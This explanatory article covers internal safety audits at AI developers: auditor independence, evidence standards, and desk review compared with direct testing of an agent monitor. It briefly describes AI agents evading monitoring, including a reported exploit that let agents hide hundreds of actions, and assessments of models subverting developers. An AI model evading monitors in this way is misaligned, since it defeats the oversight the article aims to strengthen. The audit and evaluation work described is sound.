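# Internal safety audits at AI developers: direct testing compared with review of the developer's own reports

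## What is an internal safety audit, and how does testing differ from desk review?

In an internal safety audit, a team inside an AI company checks whether the company's own safety measures exist and work. The team reports to the board of directors and is independent of the managers whose work it examines. The audit covers risks of serious harm, such as a model helping someone break into a network or build a biological weapon, a thief copying the model, or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) doing something nobody authorised. An auditor can read what the company's safety staff have written about these dangers, or can test the models, logs and software directly.

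An internal safety audit applies the corporate governance function of internal audit to an AI developer's measures against serious harm. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that people loosely call any audit internal if the auditor works for the organisation. In the strict sense, internal audit is a standing function, usually a team under a chief audit executive, that evaluates a company's risk management, controls and governance and reports to the board, typically through its audit committee. The discipline dates from the 1930s, and Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe it as standard in listed firms, financial companies and public bodies.

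Auditors call any measure for managing a risk a control, such as an access rule, a monitor or a sign-off before release. The auditor gives the board assurance, which is an evidence-based conclusion that the controls are adequate and work.

Boards need this because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them, which may be what the executives think the board wants to hear. A chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, while the chief audit executive, in Schuett's account, tells the board how far to trust that report, for instance by warning that the method behind a risk estimate is flawed. Schuett cites OpenAI, where in 2023 directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. He concedes that it is difficult to tell what, if anything, an internal audit function would have changed.

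### One control, three lines

The usual description of who does what is the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body. Britain's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms used "three lines of defence", according to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026). The IIA popularised the model in 2013 and dropped the word "defence" in 2020. It published a new statement on July 8, 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*, 2026), but the roles are the same. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, finds the core structure intact.

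Suppose a developer lets AI agents write and run code on its internal network. An engineer builds and operates a monitor, a program that reads each action an agent takes, scores how suspicious it looks, and alerts a person when the score passes a threshold. The engineer and the managers above her are the first line. They run this control and are accountable if an agent does damage.

The second line is a safety team that decides which agents the monitor must cover, what its threshold is, and how soon somebody must look at an alert. The team follows the results from week to week and objects when an engineer wants to switch the monitor off because it slows a job down.

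The internal auditor, in the third line, has no say over the threshold. He checks the work of both the engineer and the safety team. He examines whether the rules cover the agents they should, whether the monitor ran on all of them, whether people looked at the alerts, and whether the figures the safety team reported upward match what the monitor recorded. He then reports his findings to the board.

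A strong safety team does not make the auditor unnecessary, even if the team can go straight to the board. According to the updated text of the IIA's 2020 paper, second-line staff contribute to management's decisions and so are "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities". The paper allows one person to hold both first-line and second-line duties, which is easy to imagine at an AI developer where the researchers who build a safeguard are also best able to judge it. Third-line staff must stay out of such arrangements and may not give assurance on work for which they are, or recently were, responsible.

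The boundary is less clear in practice. Protecht, which sells risk-management software, objects that a companion paper from July 2026 lets auditors take on a range of tasks that risk teams commonly perform. Protecht has customers in both groups, but its concern is fair for AI developers, because an auditor who helps design the monitor's alert rules will later find it awkward to report that those rules were bad.

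### What an audit adds to evaluation, red-teaming and compliance monitoring

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. AI companies already do a great deal of checking that is not audit. The paper defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. It proposes audits by outside parties, but its definitions apply equally well inside a company.

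To test the monitor, an evaluator might plant a hundred forbidden actions and count how many it catches. A red team would play the attacker and look for a way to get an agent past the monitor. Compliance monitoring, the routine work of the second line, means checking each week that teams have the monitor switched on. An auditor may use all these results, and Schuett suggests that internal audit could itself commission an outside red team to probe a developer's security. But the auditor also examines the checks themselves, asking who chose the hundred actions and whether they resemble what a real agent would try. Schuett gives several reasons to do this: developers may never have tested for some capabilities, laboratory results may not carry over to real use, and the people who run an evaluation often built the model and want to ship it.

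METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, regards itself as a research organisation, but Schuett counts it as an auditor because developers have commissioned it to evaluate their models.

### What a developer writes about itself

A self-report is a developer's own account of its safety work. Some of these accounts are public and others stay inside the company.

- System card: the developer describes how it tested a new model, what the model did, and which safeguards it has put around it.
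- Risk report: the developer states how much danger it believes its models pose with the safeguards in place, and why it finds that level acceptable.
- Safety case: the developer argues, step by step and with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.
- Incident register: staff list what has gone wrong and what they did about it.
- Internal test reports and control documents: staff record how a safeguard is meant to work and how it did when they tried it.
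- Remediation statement: the developer declares that it has fixed a known fault.

The safety framework is the developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. It is a promise about how the developer will act, and an auditor checks the accounts above against it.

A developer's own account can be accurate in every line and still mislead by leaving something out. If an incident register has ten accurate entries and omits an eleventh incident, a reviewer can't detect the omission from the register alone. Brundage and colleagues raise the same difficulty about what developers publish, saying that readers can rarely establish the exact conditions of a test or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

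### Reading and testing

In a desk review, the auditor relies on self-reports, policies and written answers without examining the systems they describe. In direct testing, the auditor examines models, logs, code or controls first-hand, or repeats the work being checked.

Gomez and colleagues sort the information an internal auditor might want into four kinds. Structural information, such as policies and organisation charts, and procedural information, such as internal reports and the designs of controls, are material for desk review. Technical information covers evaluations, logs, monitoring systems, codebases and infrastructure, and an auditor who works on these directly is testing. Operational information covers interviews, incident records and the outputs of the company's own tests, and it falls between desk review and testing. An interview can be very revealing, but it still gives the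 auditor an employee's account of the system.

A desk reviewer assessing the agent monitor reads the rules, the design document and the last few months of summaries, and sends the safety team questions. A good reviewer may find that the rules omit a whole class of agents. This is a flaw in design effectiveness, because the control would fail even if everyone followed it as written. Operating effectiveness is whether the monitor actually worked over a period, and a tester has more evidence for judging it. She can search the network's own record of agent sessions for sessions that never reached the monitor, have an agent attempt a harmless but forbidden action and check whether it triggers an alert, or read the code for ways to bypass the monitor.

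Apollo Research, an outside group that studies whether models deceive their developers, agreed in November 2026 to examine four propositions at OpenAI: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The commentator thezvi quotes these propositions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI describes this first round of assessments as a complement to its safety cases. A desk reviewer could judge whether the argument for each proposition is coherent and whether the cited evidence supports it. Apollo can also look for counterexamples, because it is to receive training checkpoints (saved copies of a model from partway through training), monitoring systems, records of flagged behaviour and the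 computing power to run its own tests.

In practice auditors mix the methods and vary in how much they take on trust. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to describe this variation, from lower levels where the auditor relies heavily on information from the company to the highest, where the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible.

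### Who checks, and what they look at

An auditor can come from inside or outside the company, and can examine either reports or systems. These two choices are independent, so there are four combinations, but people debating AI auditing tend to conflate them.

Schuett proposes that internal auditors review documents, interview staff and attend meetings to find out whether a developer keeps to its safety framework. He is concerned about box-ticking. Frameworks can require a developer to pause when its safeguards fall short, and because a pause is extremely costly, the people who judge the safeguards have strong incentives to find them adequate. An auditor might notice such box-ticking from minutes and conversations, without testing a model.

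A company's own staff can also test its models, as Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team does, whether or not such a team meets the strict definition of internal audit. Schuett points to the team as a template for auditors with the technical skill to probe a model for deceptive capabilities and tendencies.

Schuett's own article is an example of an outsider's review based on reports. He concluded from public information that the leading developers did not seem to have internal audit functions. He cautions that a developer might have such a structure and not have made it public, or might call it something else.

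The fourth combination is an outsider who tests systems. Between July 21 and August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its internal monitoring system, with access to code, documentation and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI later told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The two organisations had not verified the fixes, so their evidence for the repairs was a remediation statement rather than a test.

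An outsider who reads only what the company hands over may know less about the monitor than an employee with access to its logs, even though the outsider has less reason to please management.

### Why "on-site" does not settle the matter

On-site work takes place on the developer's premises or inside its internal systems. It often comes with real access, but the term describes only a location. Brundage and colleagues suggest that one way for a company to protect secrets is to show certain information on its premises to a few members of an audit team under a strict confidentiality agreement. If that information consists of documents, the work is still a desk review. By contrast, a tester working remotely with full access to an unreleased model can run thousands of experiments on it.

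Access can vary widely even among embedded assessors, the outside evaluators who now work for months inside AI companies. Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company says that what assessors receive depends on the needs of each evaluation and may include model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

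That is enough for direct testing, but it leaves other gaps. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. A tester who has the source code but can't talk to staff may examine one safeguard thoroughly and never hear about another that worries the engineers.

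### What the board knows after a clean desk review

If the internal auditor reads everything the safety team has on the agent monitor and finds nothing wrong, the board learns that rules exist, that somebody with authority approved them, and that they would cover the right agents if people followed them. It also learns that the summaries match the risk report and that each alert in the record has a name beside it. Before the review, the directors had only the executives' word for any of this.

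They still do not know whether the monitor ran on every agent, whether the register lists every incident, or whether an agent could bypass the monitor. The exploit that METR and Redwood found would be unlikely to appear in a document unless an engineer had already discovered it and written it down. The absence of such a note would not be reassuring, because a safety team that never looked for a flaw can file the same clean report as one that looked hard and found none. A board cannot have everything tested, so it has to decide which controls need direct testing and for which it will accept the safety team's account.

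## How independent must an internal auditor be, and what may be kept from them?

An internal auditor is paid by the same company as the people who run the safeguards he audits, so a board that relies on his account needs some reason to think they have not influenced him. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) define independence as freedom from conditions that may impair the audit function's ability to do its work in an unbiased way. Independence is a property of the function and depends on such things as its reporting line, budget and access to records, whereas objectivity is an individual auditor's unbiased state of mind. An auditor at an AI developer might report straight to the board but go easy on the safety team because he used to work there. Another might be fair but never see the logs because the executive above him won't release them.

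The Standards came out on January 9, 2024, and took effect on January 9, 2025, according to the IIA's *Conformance Readiness Assessment Tool* (2024). They apply to anyone who provides internal audit services, whether as an employee or a contractor. In the Standards, "must" marks an unconditional requirement and "should" marks a preferred practice.

The Standards place their requirements on auditors. The IIA lists what it needs from directors and executives as "essential conditions". If the board or the executives reject one, the chief audit executive must explain, with examples, how its absence may affect the audit function. If all sides agree that the condition is unnecessary, the chief audit executive must record the reasons and whatever replaces it. A chief audit executive who disagrees may conclude that the function cannot conform to the Standards, and should document why and make the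 record available to an outside assessor. A developer that refused every condition would therefore face no penalty under the Standards, but its auditors could not honestly claim to follow them.

### Mandate, charter and the chief audit executive

Under Standard 6.1, the board sets the audit function's mandate, which the IIA defines as the function's authority, role and responsibilities. Standard 6.2 requires the chief audit executive to write the mandate into a charter, which the board approves. The charter must cover at least the purpose of internal auditing, a commitment to the Standards, the scope and types of service, the support the board expects from management, and the function's position and reporting lines.

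Standard 7.1 requires the board to have a direct reporting relationship with the chief audit executive, authorise his appointment and removal, and give him opportunities to speak to directors without senior management present. The IIA recommends holding these private meetings at least once a year, and preferably every quarter. At least once a year, he must confirm to the board that the audit function is independent and report any incident that may have impaired its independence. If he and senior management disagree about the scope or findings of an audit, Standard 8.1 requires him to give the board the facts so that directors can decide whether to intervene.

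These rules protect the chief audit executive's job better than his pay. The board authorises his dismissal, but it only gives senior management input on his performance review and pay. He usually also reports to an executive day today, and the IIA prefers this to be the chief executive, because an auditor placed that high has the standing to challenge other managers. It gives the example of a conflict in which an auditor reports to the chief financial officer and audits the treasury, which the same officer runs. An AI developer would make the equivalent mistake if its auditor reported to the head of research and examined training runs. Reporting to the chief executive avoids this, but the person who decides whether to launch a model may then have a say in the auditor's bonus.

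A small developer may have no real board. The Standards then treat the highest governing person or group as the board, even if that is the head of the company. Standard 7.1 requires the chief audit executive to document how such a structure limits their independence and which safeguards could make up for those limits.

### Access, and how a mandate can limit it

Under Standard 6.3, the board and senior management should let auditors see any records, talk to any staff and inspect any property "necessary to fulfill the internal audit mandate". The mandate therefore limits their access, and according to the IIA, the scope of internal audit may cover all or only part of an organisation's activities. This makes the scope clause of a charter more important than the access clause. If a board approved a mandate that left out model training, its auditors could have unrestricted access in the sense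 of Standard 6.3 and still never examine a training run.

British and Irish practice is stricter on this point. *Independence and Objectivity*, guidance from the Chartered IIA, the profession's body in both countries, summarises an Internal Audit Code of Practice that took effect there in January 2025. The code's fifth principle is that the scope should be unrestricted and auditors should be able to look at every aspect of the organisation. The code (Chartered IIA, 2024) also calls for a public charter. If an AI developer published its charter, outsiders could see whether the board had left anything out.

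An audit can have unrestricted scope without every auditor having access to everything. Auditors must follow the company's security rules, and the IIA accepts that a company may monitor their access. The company should withdraw permissions that auditors no longer need. For example, an auditor checking who can copy a model's weights, the file of learned numbers that a thief would want, needs the permission settings and the access log, and perhaps a supervised attempt to copy a dummy file. The auditor doesn't need the weights themselves, so the security team can reasonably withhold them, but it has no comparable reason to withhold the log.

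### The researcher who moves to audit

Under the IIA's Standard 2.2, internal auditors must refrain from assessing specific activities for which they were previously responsible. The IIA also presumes that an auditor's objectivity is impaired if they provide assurance on an activity for which they were responsible in the previous 12 months. This presumption ends after 12 months, but the first rule has no time limit, so auditors still may not assess their own past work.

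Standard 7.1 has a similar rule for chief audit executives who temporarily run an activity other than audit. An independent third party must provide assurance on that activity during the assignment and for 12 months afterwards. According to the guidance, the perception of impairment may last longer.

Suppose a safety researcher spends 2025 helping to build an evaluation of how well a model can break into computer networks. She writes half the tasks and designs the program that scores the answers. Under the developer's safety framework, a high score triggers extra safeguards before launch. In March 2026 she moves to the audit team, where she understands the evaluation better than anyone else. In September the chief audit executive wants someone to check whether the evaluation is sound.

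She can't take the assignment, because only six months have passed and she would be judging her own scoring program. The IIA calls the danger self-review bias, a lack of critical perspective on one's own work that may lead to overlooked mistakes. If the program marks a model's correct answer wrong because of unusual formatting, she is unlikely to notice, since she would have fixed the fault if it had occurred to her. Standard 2.3 requires her to disclose the problem to the chief audit executive or a supervisor. If the chief audit executive finds that it affects her ability to be objective, he must discuss it with the evaluation team's managers, the board or senior management and decide what to do.

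The guidance suggests assigning another auditor, rescheduling the audit, adjusting its scope, or outsourcing its performance or supervision. Rescheduling would be a poor choice here. The presumption would have lapsed by March 2027, but she would still be auditing her own scoring program, and the developer would have kept relying on an unaudited test in the meantime. Limiting her to the tasks that other people wrote would not help either, because her program scores those too. A colleague or an outsider should do the audit and interview her as one of the people who built the evaluation. Her answers are useful evidence, but whoever does the audit still needs to check them.

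She can audit other things straight away, such as whether engineers' permissions to copy the model match the company's rules. An evaluation that her old team built without her is a harder case. She was never responsible for it, so the 12-month presumption doesn't strictly apply. But the IIA warns of familiarity bias, in which assumptions from past experience weaken an auditor's scepticism. It also notes that close personal relationships may create a conflict of interest. She would be assessing her future manager if she is only on loan to audit and expects to rejoin the team next year.

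The IIA permits such rotations and also allows experts from elsewhere in the company to help with an engagement as guest auditors, but the chief audit executive must watch for impairments and add safeguards. An AI developer would probably need both arrangements, because few people understand these evaluations and many of those who do have helped to build them. Giving advice can create the same problem as earlier employment. If the audit team has advised on an evaluation's design and later audits it, Standard 2.2 requires the chief audit executive to confirm that the advice does not impair objectivity and to choose the staff accordingly.

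Money is another source of bias. The IIA lists investments among the financial ties that may be, or appear to be, conflicts of interest, and it warns against judging auditors by the revenue growth of the activity they review. An auditor who owns shares in the AI company he works for may lose money if his finding delays a launch. Paying auditors in cash rather than shares would reduce this conflict, but it might make experienced safety researchers harder to recruit.

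### From risk to audit plan

An independent auditor is of limited use if he examines only minor matters such as travel expenses. Standard 9.4 requires the chief audit executive to assess the organisation's strategies, objectives and risks at least annually, document the assessment, and base the audit plan on it. The board and senior management contribute to the assessment, and the board approves the plan.

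One method the IIA describes starts with an "audit universe", a list of the units, processes and systems that auditors could examine. At an AI developer this might include the agent monitor, the dangerous-capability evaluations, the security around the weights, the incident register and the procedure for approving releases. The chief audit executive then compares the risk in each with what they know about its controls. If agents have wide permissions on the internal network and nobody has examined the monitor since those permissions grew, the monitor becomes a high priority. Security around the weights might wait if auditors tested it thoroughly last quarter, even though theft would be very serious.

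An internal auditor has to form their own view of the risks. The IIA's guidance is to rely on management's information about risk only after concluding that the company's risk management is effective. A developer's risk report may rate the chance of a model subverting its monitor as very low, but someone has to check how the developer reached that estimate before it can justify leaving the monitor out of the audit plan.

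The guidance also suggests updating the audit plan every six months, quarterly or even monthly where an organisation changes quickly. A developer that releases several models a year and keeps giving its agents new permissions would need to revise it often. With an annual plan, auditors could end up examining a safeguard for a model the company has already replaced.

The board should also be able to see what the plan leaves out. The chief audit executive must explain why any high-risk area has no assurance engagement and how any shortage of resources limits coverage. The IIA recommends listing the audits that would come next if there were more resources. If the security of the model's weights is first on that list, directors can decide whether to pay for more auditors or accept the gap.

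### When management narrows the scope or refuses access

Suppose an auditor wants the network's own record of agent sessions, so that he can compare it with the monitor's. The head of infrastructure refuses, because the record contains customer data, and offers monthly totals instead. The IIA calls this a scope limitation, meaning a condition that prevents auditors from doing the work as planned. A lack of resources can be one too, and auditors should consider whether a request to leave something out, or to finish sooner, amounts to the same thing. Standards 13.3 and 15.1 prescribe what happens next:

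1. The auditor must discuss the limitation with management and try to resolve it. Here they might agree on a copy of the record without the customers' content.
2. If they can't agree, the chief audit executive must take the matter to the board.
3. If the limitation remains, the final report must explain it.

The explanation is especially important if the board sides with management. Stating that the auditor saw only monthly totals, not the sessions behind them, makes it harder to cite the audit later as proof that the monitor covered every agent. Standard 1.1 also forbids auditors to conceal or omit findings, so a manager who asks an auditor to soften the explanation is asking them to break their profession's rules.

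Auditors' formal control over scope has become a little less clear. The 2017 rules stated flatly that the internal auditor determines the nature and scope of an assurance engagement. The IIA's *Two-way Mapping* (2024) pairs that sentence with newer guidance, under which auditors present their initial scope to management and the two sides adjust it if necessary. Under other guidance in the 2024 Standards, auditors still "primarily" determine the scope. Consulting the engineers is useful because they know where the records are and which systems are fragile. But discussing the scope with them also gives a team the chance to steer an auditor away from something it doesn't want examined.

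If the chief audit executive concludes that management has accepted more risk than the company's stated tolerance, Standard 11.5 requires the executive to discuss it with senior management and, if that does not resolve the matter, to escalate it to the board. Under the standard, the executive is not responsible for resolving the risk. The escalation requirement is hard to apply at a developer that has never stated how much risk it will tolerate, because the auditor has nothing to compare management's decision with.

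The IIA provides no general procedure for auditors to take a concern beyond the board. Standard 5.2 forbids them to disclose confidential information to unauthorised parties unless they have a legal or professional responsibility to do so. Standard 1.3 requires them to report any breach of law they find to people or bodies with the authority to act, as laws and company policies specify. If a safety failure breaks no law and the board has chosen to accept it, the procedure gives the auditor no further step to take.

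### Who checks the auditor

Standard 8.4 requires an external quality assessment of the audit function at least once every five years, by a qualified and independent assessor or team. The function may instead assess itself and have an independent assessor validate the result. At least one assessor must be a Certified Internal Auditor, the IIA's own credential. The board must require the assessor to send it the complete results directly, so that the chief audit executive can't edit them first.

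Employees from another department do not count as independent assessors, and neither do two organisations that review each other. A rotation among three or more peer organisations may qualify. Two AI developers therefore could not certify each other's audit teams, although three might be able to set up a rotation if they trusted one another with confidential information.

Five years is a long gap between assessments of a safety audit team, since the models, the safeguards and most of the staff may change in that time. The IIA suggests more frequent assessments after a change of leadership, high staff turnover or a significant change in methods. Assessors may also lack relevant expertise, because the credential is mandatory but experience in the organisation's industry is only something to consider when choosing the assessment team. They could confirm that auditors have a proper charter, keep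 good workpapers and report to the right people, without being able to tell whether the auditors' test of an agent monitor was any good.

### How banks differ

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, gives internal audit firmer backing. Its 2012 document *The internal audit function in banks* contains 20 principles and draws on lessons from the financial crisis. In the current text on the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) website, the Committee encourages bank auditors to comply with professional standards such as the IIA's, and notes that large and internationally active banks typically have an audit committee to oversee the auditors.

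The Committee's principles for bank governance, which Better Regulation reprints, are more direct about access than the IIA. The board and senior management should give auditors "full and unconditional access" to records and data. The principles also rule out "dual hatting", in which the head of a control function holds a second role. But the IIA lets a chief audit executive take on non-audit work if the charter documents it and somebody independent provides assurance on that work.

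The largest difference between banks and AI developers is that an outside supervisor checks a bank's internal auditors. The Basel Committee's guidance covers both what supervisors should expect of an internal audit function and how they should assess it. A bank's board that ignored its auditors would have to explain why to a supervisor. An AI developer could write the Basel rules on access and second roles into its charter, but it can't create this outside supervision itself.

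### Can an employee be independent of the employer?

The long-standing objection to internal audit is that none of these rules make employees independent. Their salaries, promotions and perhaps savings depend on the company, and they socialize with the people they audit. Reporting directly to the board does not help if the directors, like the chief executive, want the launch to go ahead.

The profession replies that independence never meant separation from the organisation. The Chartered IIA says that independence gives auditors a structure for working without interference, and objectivity lets them make unbiased judgements within it. Auditors need both, because an independent auditor may still be biased and an objective one may still come under pressure from management. The guidance recommends rotating auditors between areas so that they do not grow too comfortable with the people they review.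 It acknowledges that dealing with compromised independence is "not always an easy task" and points to the professional duty of courage.

This answer is reasonable when the pressure comes from below the board. A head of research who wants to suppress a finding about an evaluation can't dismiss the auditor, who can report it to people above her. The answer is much weaker when the whole company stands to gain. If a rival is about to release a better model, the directors, the executives and an auditor who owns shares may all prefer to hear that the safeguards are adequate, and the profession relies largely on the auditor's own character to counter that.

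## When may an auditor rely on documents, and when must they test?

Even an honest and independent auditor has to decide which of a developer's claims to believe. Suppose the developer's safety team says that a person reviews every flagged agent run within a day. A run is one agent's work on one task from start to finish, and a flag is an alert from the monitor. The auditor can accept the statement, ask for records of the reviews, or repeat some of the reviews. Auditors' rules of evidence predate AI agents, but they apply fairly easily to this control.

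### What counts as good evidence

The IIA's Standard 14.1 requires auditors to gather information that is relevant, reliable and sufficient. Relevant information fits the audit's objectives and scope and contributes to its results. Reliable information is factual and current. Information is sufficient when a prudent, informed and competent person could repeat the work and reach the same conclusions.

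Under the standard, information is more reliable if the auditor obtained it directly or from an independent source, if other information corroborates it, or if it comes from a system with effective governance, risk management and controls. A screenshot of the review queue, emailed by the head of the safety team, is neither first-hand nor independent. A second screenshot from the same person adds little corroboration. The auditor can't assume that the queue is well controlled either, because that is part of what he is auditing.

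Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist. A developer might keep no record of who reviewed which run, for example. In 2024 the IIA added a requirement that auditors who can't obtain relevant evidence must decide whether to report its absence as a finding, a situation its 2017 rules did not cover. The board could then learn that nobody can show the reviews happened, even if the auditor can't prove that any were missed.

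The IIA's guidance suggests interviews, walk-throughs, confirmation from an independent person, physical inspection and direct access to the organisation's systems. It does not rank these methods, but the IIA's preference for first-hand information implies a rough order.

American rules for financial audits are more explicit. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of listed companies in the United States, covers audit evidence in *AS 1105* and audits of internal control over financial reporting in *AS 2201*. Neither standard binds an internal auditor who examines AI safeguards, but most of the reasoning about evidence in both would apply equally well to that work.

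*AS 2201* lists four ways to test a control, from the one that ordinarily produces the least evidence to the one that produces the most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and reperformance. Inquiry alone does not provide enough evidence to conclude whether a control is effective.

### Testing the one-day review

**Inquiry.** The auditor asks the reviewers how they handle a flagged run, who is on duty, what they look for and what happens at weekends. Their answers may be sincere and still wrong, because reviewers know only about the flags that reached them. Admitting a problem is more useful to the auditor than denying one, because, as the PCAOB notes, auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. If a reviewer says that Friday night's flags wait until Monday, the auditor only needs to confirm this in the records.

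Suppose an auditor spends an afternoon watching a reviewer open flags, read the runs and record her decisions. He learns that the review queue exists and that she understands the job. But the PCAOB warns that observation provides evidence only about the moment it takes place, and that being watched may change how people work. A reviewer who usually skims the runs will probably read them carefully with an auditor next to her.

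In an inspection, the auditor takes flags from the monitor's own record and checks when the monitor raised each one, who closed it, and when. Inspection can cover six months of reviews, which observation could not. But a timestamp proves only that somebody closed the flag. If a reviewer closed forty flags in two minutes, she met the one-day deadline but can't have read the runs.

In **reperformance**, the auditor reviews some of the same runs without looking at the original decisions, then compares the results. If he would have stopped the agent in three runs that the reviewer cleared, the reviews are on time but missing problems. This is the best evidence of the four, but it demands the most of the auditor, who must judge an agent's behaviour at least as well as the reviewer.

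Asking written questions is desk review, while observation and reperformance are direct testing. Inspection can be either. An auditor does a desk review by reading the safety team's monthly summary of reviews, and tests directly by extracting the flags and timestamps from the monitor's record. All four procedures cover only the runs that the monitor flagged. Checking whether it flags the right runs requires tests designed for AI systems.

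### Checking what the company supplies

Internal auditors get most of their evidence from the company they audit. Under *AS 1105*, auditors who use information produced by the company must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to keep it so. They must also decide whether it is precise and detailed enough for their purpose.

Suppose the safety team reports that staff reviewed 98% of flags within a day. The auditor can recalculate the percentage from the record of flags, but he also needs to check that the record contains every flag, including any that staff deleted as duplicates. He should find out whether "a day" means 24 hours or the end of the next working day. A single percentage for the whole period may also be too coarse. If the late reviews all date from one holiday week, agents ran for that week with little supervision.

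Auditors also need to check documents from outside the company if the company supplies them. Amendments in the Federal Register (2024) specified how auditors must do this for electronic information. For example, a developer might forward a file from its cloud provider showing how much computing its agents used. Under the amended *AS 1105*, the auditor should understand how the company received and stored the file, and either test whether anyone modified it or test the controls over its handling. Asking the provider directly would be better, because evidence from a knowledgeable, independent source is generally more reliable.

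Professional accountants often fall short in testing whether data and reports are accurate and complete. The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) lists this testing among the common areas of deficiency that its staff identified in 2021 and 2022. Accountants make these mistakes even though their profession has worked with sales ledgers and invoices for generations, so an auditor who is new to agent logs should expect to make similar ones.

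According to the PCAOB, an auditor can't make up for poor-quality evidence by obtaining more of the same type. An auditor who distrusts one monthly summary therefore gains little by reading the previous eleven. If two sources conflict, for example because the summary shows 400 flags and the monitor's record shows 430, the auditor should do whatever work is needed to resolve the difference.

### Relying on other people's tests

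An audit team can't repeat every test. The IIA's Standard 9.5 requires the chief audit executive to coordinate with others who provide assurance, whether outsiders or internal teams such as compliance and information security, and to consider relying on their work. The chief audit executive must document the basis for any reliance and remains responsible for the conclusions. An auditor therefore can't excuse a false "satisfactory" rating by saying that the safety team ran the tests.

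Under the IIA's guidance, auditors deciding whether to rely on another team's work should consider that team's conflicts of interest, reporting lines, expertise and methods, and whether sufficient evidence supports its findings. If the work isn't good enough, the auditors can retest it and gather more information, or do the work themselves.

The PCAOB is stricter. It says an outside auditor should not use the work of people who are low in either competence or objectivity, however strong they are in the other. As the risk associated with a control increases, the auditor needs to do more of the testing personally. This is awkward for an AI developer whose best-qualified testers helped to build the monitor. Their test results can still show an internal auditor where the weaknesses might be. But if a control is meant to prevent an agent from causing serious harm, the auditor should repeat at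 least some of the tests.

### A control on paper and a control over six months

Business customers encounter the distinction between design and operating effectiveness in the SOC 2 reports that software suppliers offer them. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses the supplier's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

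A Type 1 SOC report describes the controls as of a specified date, while a Type 2 report covers a period, usually 6 to 12 months, according to the publisher Wolters Kluwer (2022). Wolf and Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* notes that many clients prefer a Type 2 report because a Type 1 report does not assess whether the controls operate effectively. For a Type 2 report, accountants draw random samples from the whole reporting period, according to the firm's *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report*.

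For the one-day review, a Type 1 assessment might establish that on June 30 the developer had a review queue, a duty roster and a rule that would work if people followed it. A Type 2 assessment would also establish whether people followed it from January to June. If the only trained reviewer left in March and her replacement arrived in June, the board could receive an accurate Type 1 report and not learn of the gap.

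The Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists what a Type 2 report contains. Management describes the system and asserts in writing that the description is fair and that the controls were suitably designed and worked throughout the period. The accountant gives an opinion on those assertions and describes the tests and their results. An internal auditor could usefully describe its tests and results too, because this would help the board judge a clean conclusion.

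A SOC 2 report is a poor substitute for a safety audit because the accountant assesses the controls in management's description against the company's own service commitments. A developer could have an excellent report on how it protects customers' data even if nobody checked whether its reviewers notice when an agent exceeds its permissions.

### How sure is "assured"?

Accountants' services also differ in how much confidence they are meant to provide. Journal of Accountancy's *New possibilities performing attestation services* describes three services under AICPA standards. In an examination, the accountant seeks reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence, and gives an opinion. In a review, the accountant seeks limited assurance and gives a more cautious conclusion. In agreed-upon procedures, the accountant performs specific checks and reports the results without an overall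 opinion.

A director in a hurry could easily mistake a conclusion with limited assurance for one with reasonable assurance. ISCA, Singapore's professional body for chartered accountants, says the standard conclusion for a review of financial statements begins "nothing has come to our attention". For the one-day review deadline, that wording would mean that the auditor asked questions, compared some figures and noticed nothing wrong. Reasonable assurance would support a positive statement that reviewers met the deadline throughout the period.

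Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* says that an examination and a review may differ in how much evidence the accountant must obtain. ISCA says a review may be unsuitable for complex organisations such as banks and insurers, because inquiry and comparisons of figures may leave too much risk of a wrong conclusion. An AI developer with thousands of agents on its network is arguably in the same position. Its board should be wary of commissioning a "review" of a major safeguard without first asking which level of assurance it will get.

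### Conclusions that a desk review can support

An auditor can rely on documents alone to establish what the rules are, and to reach an adverse conclusion about their design if the rules leave out a class of agents.

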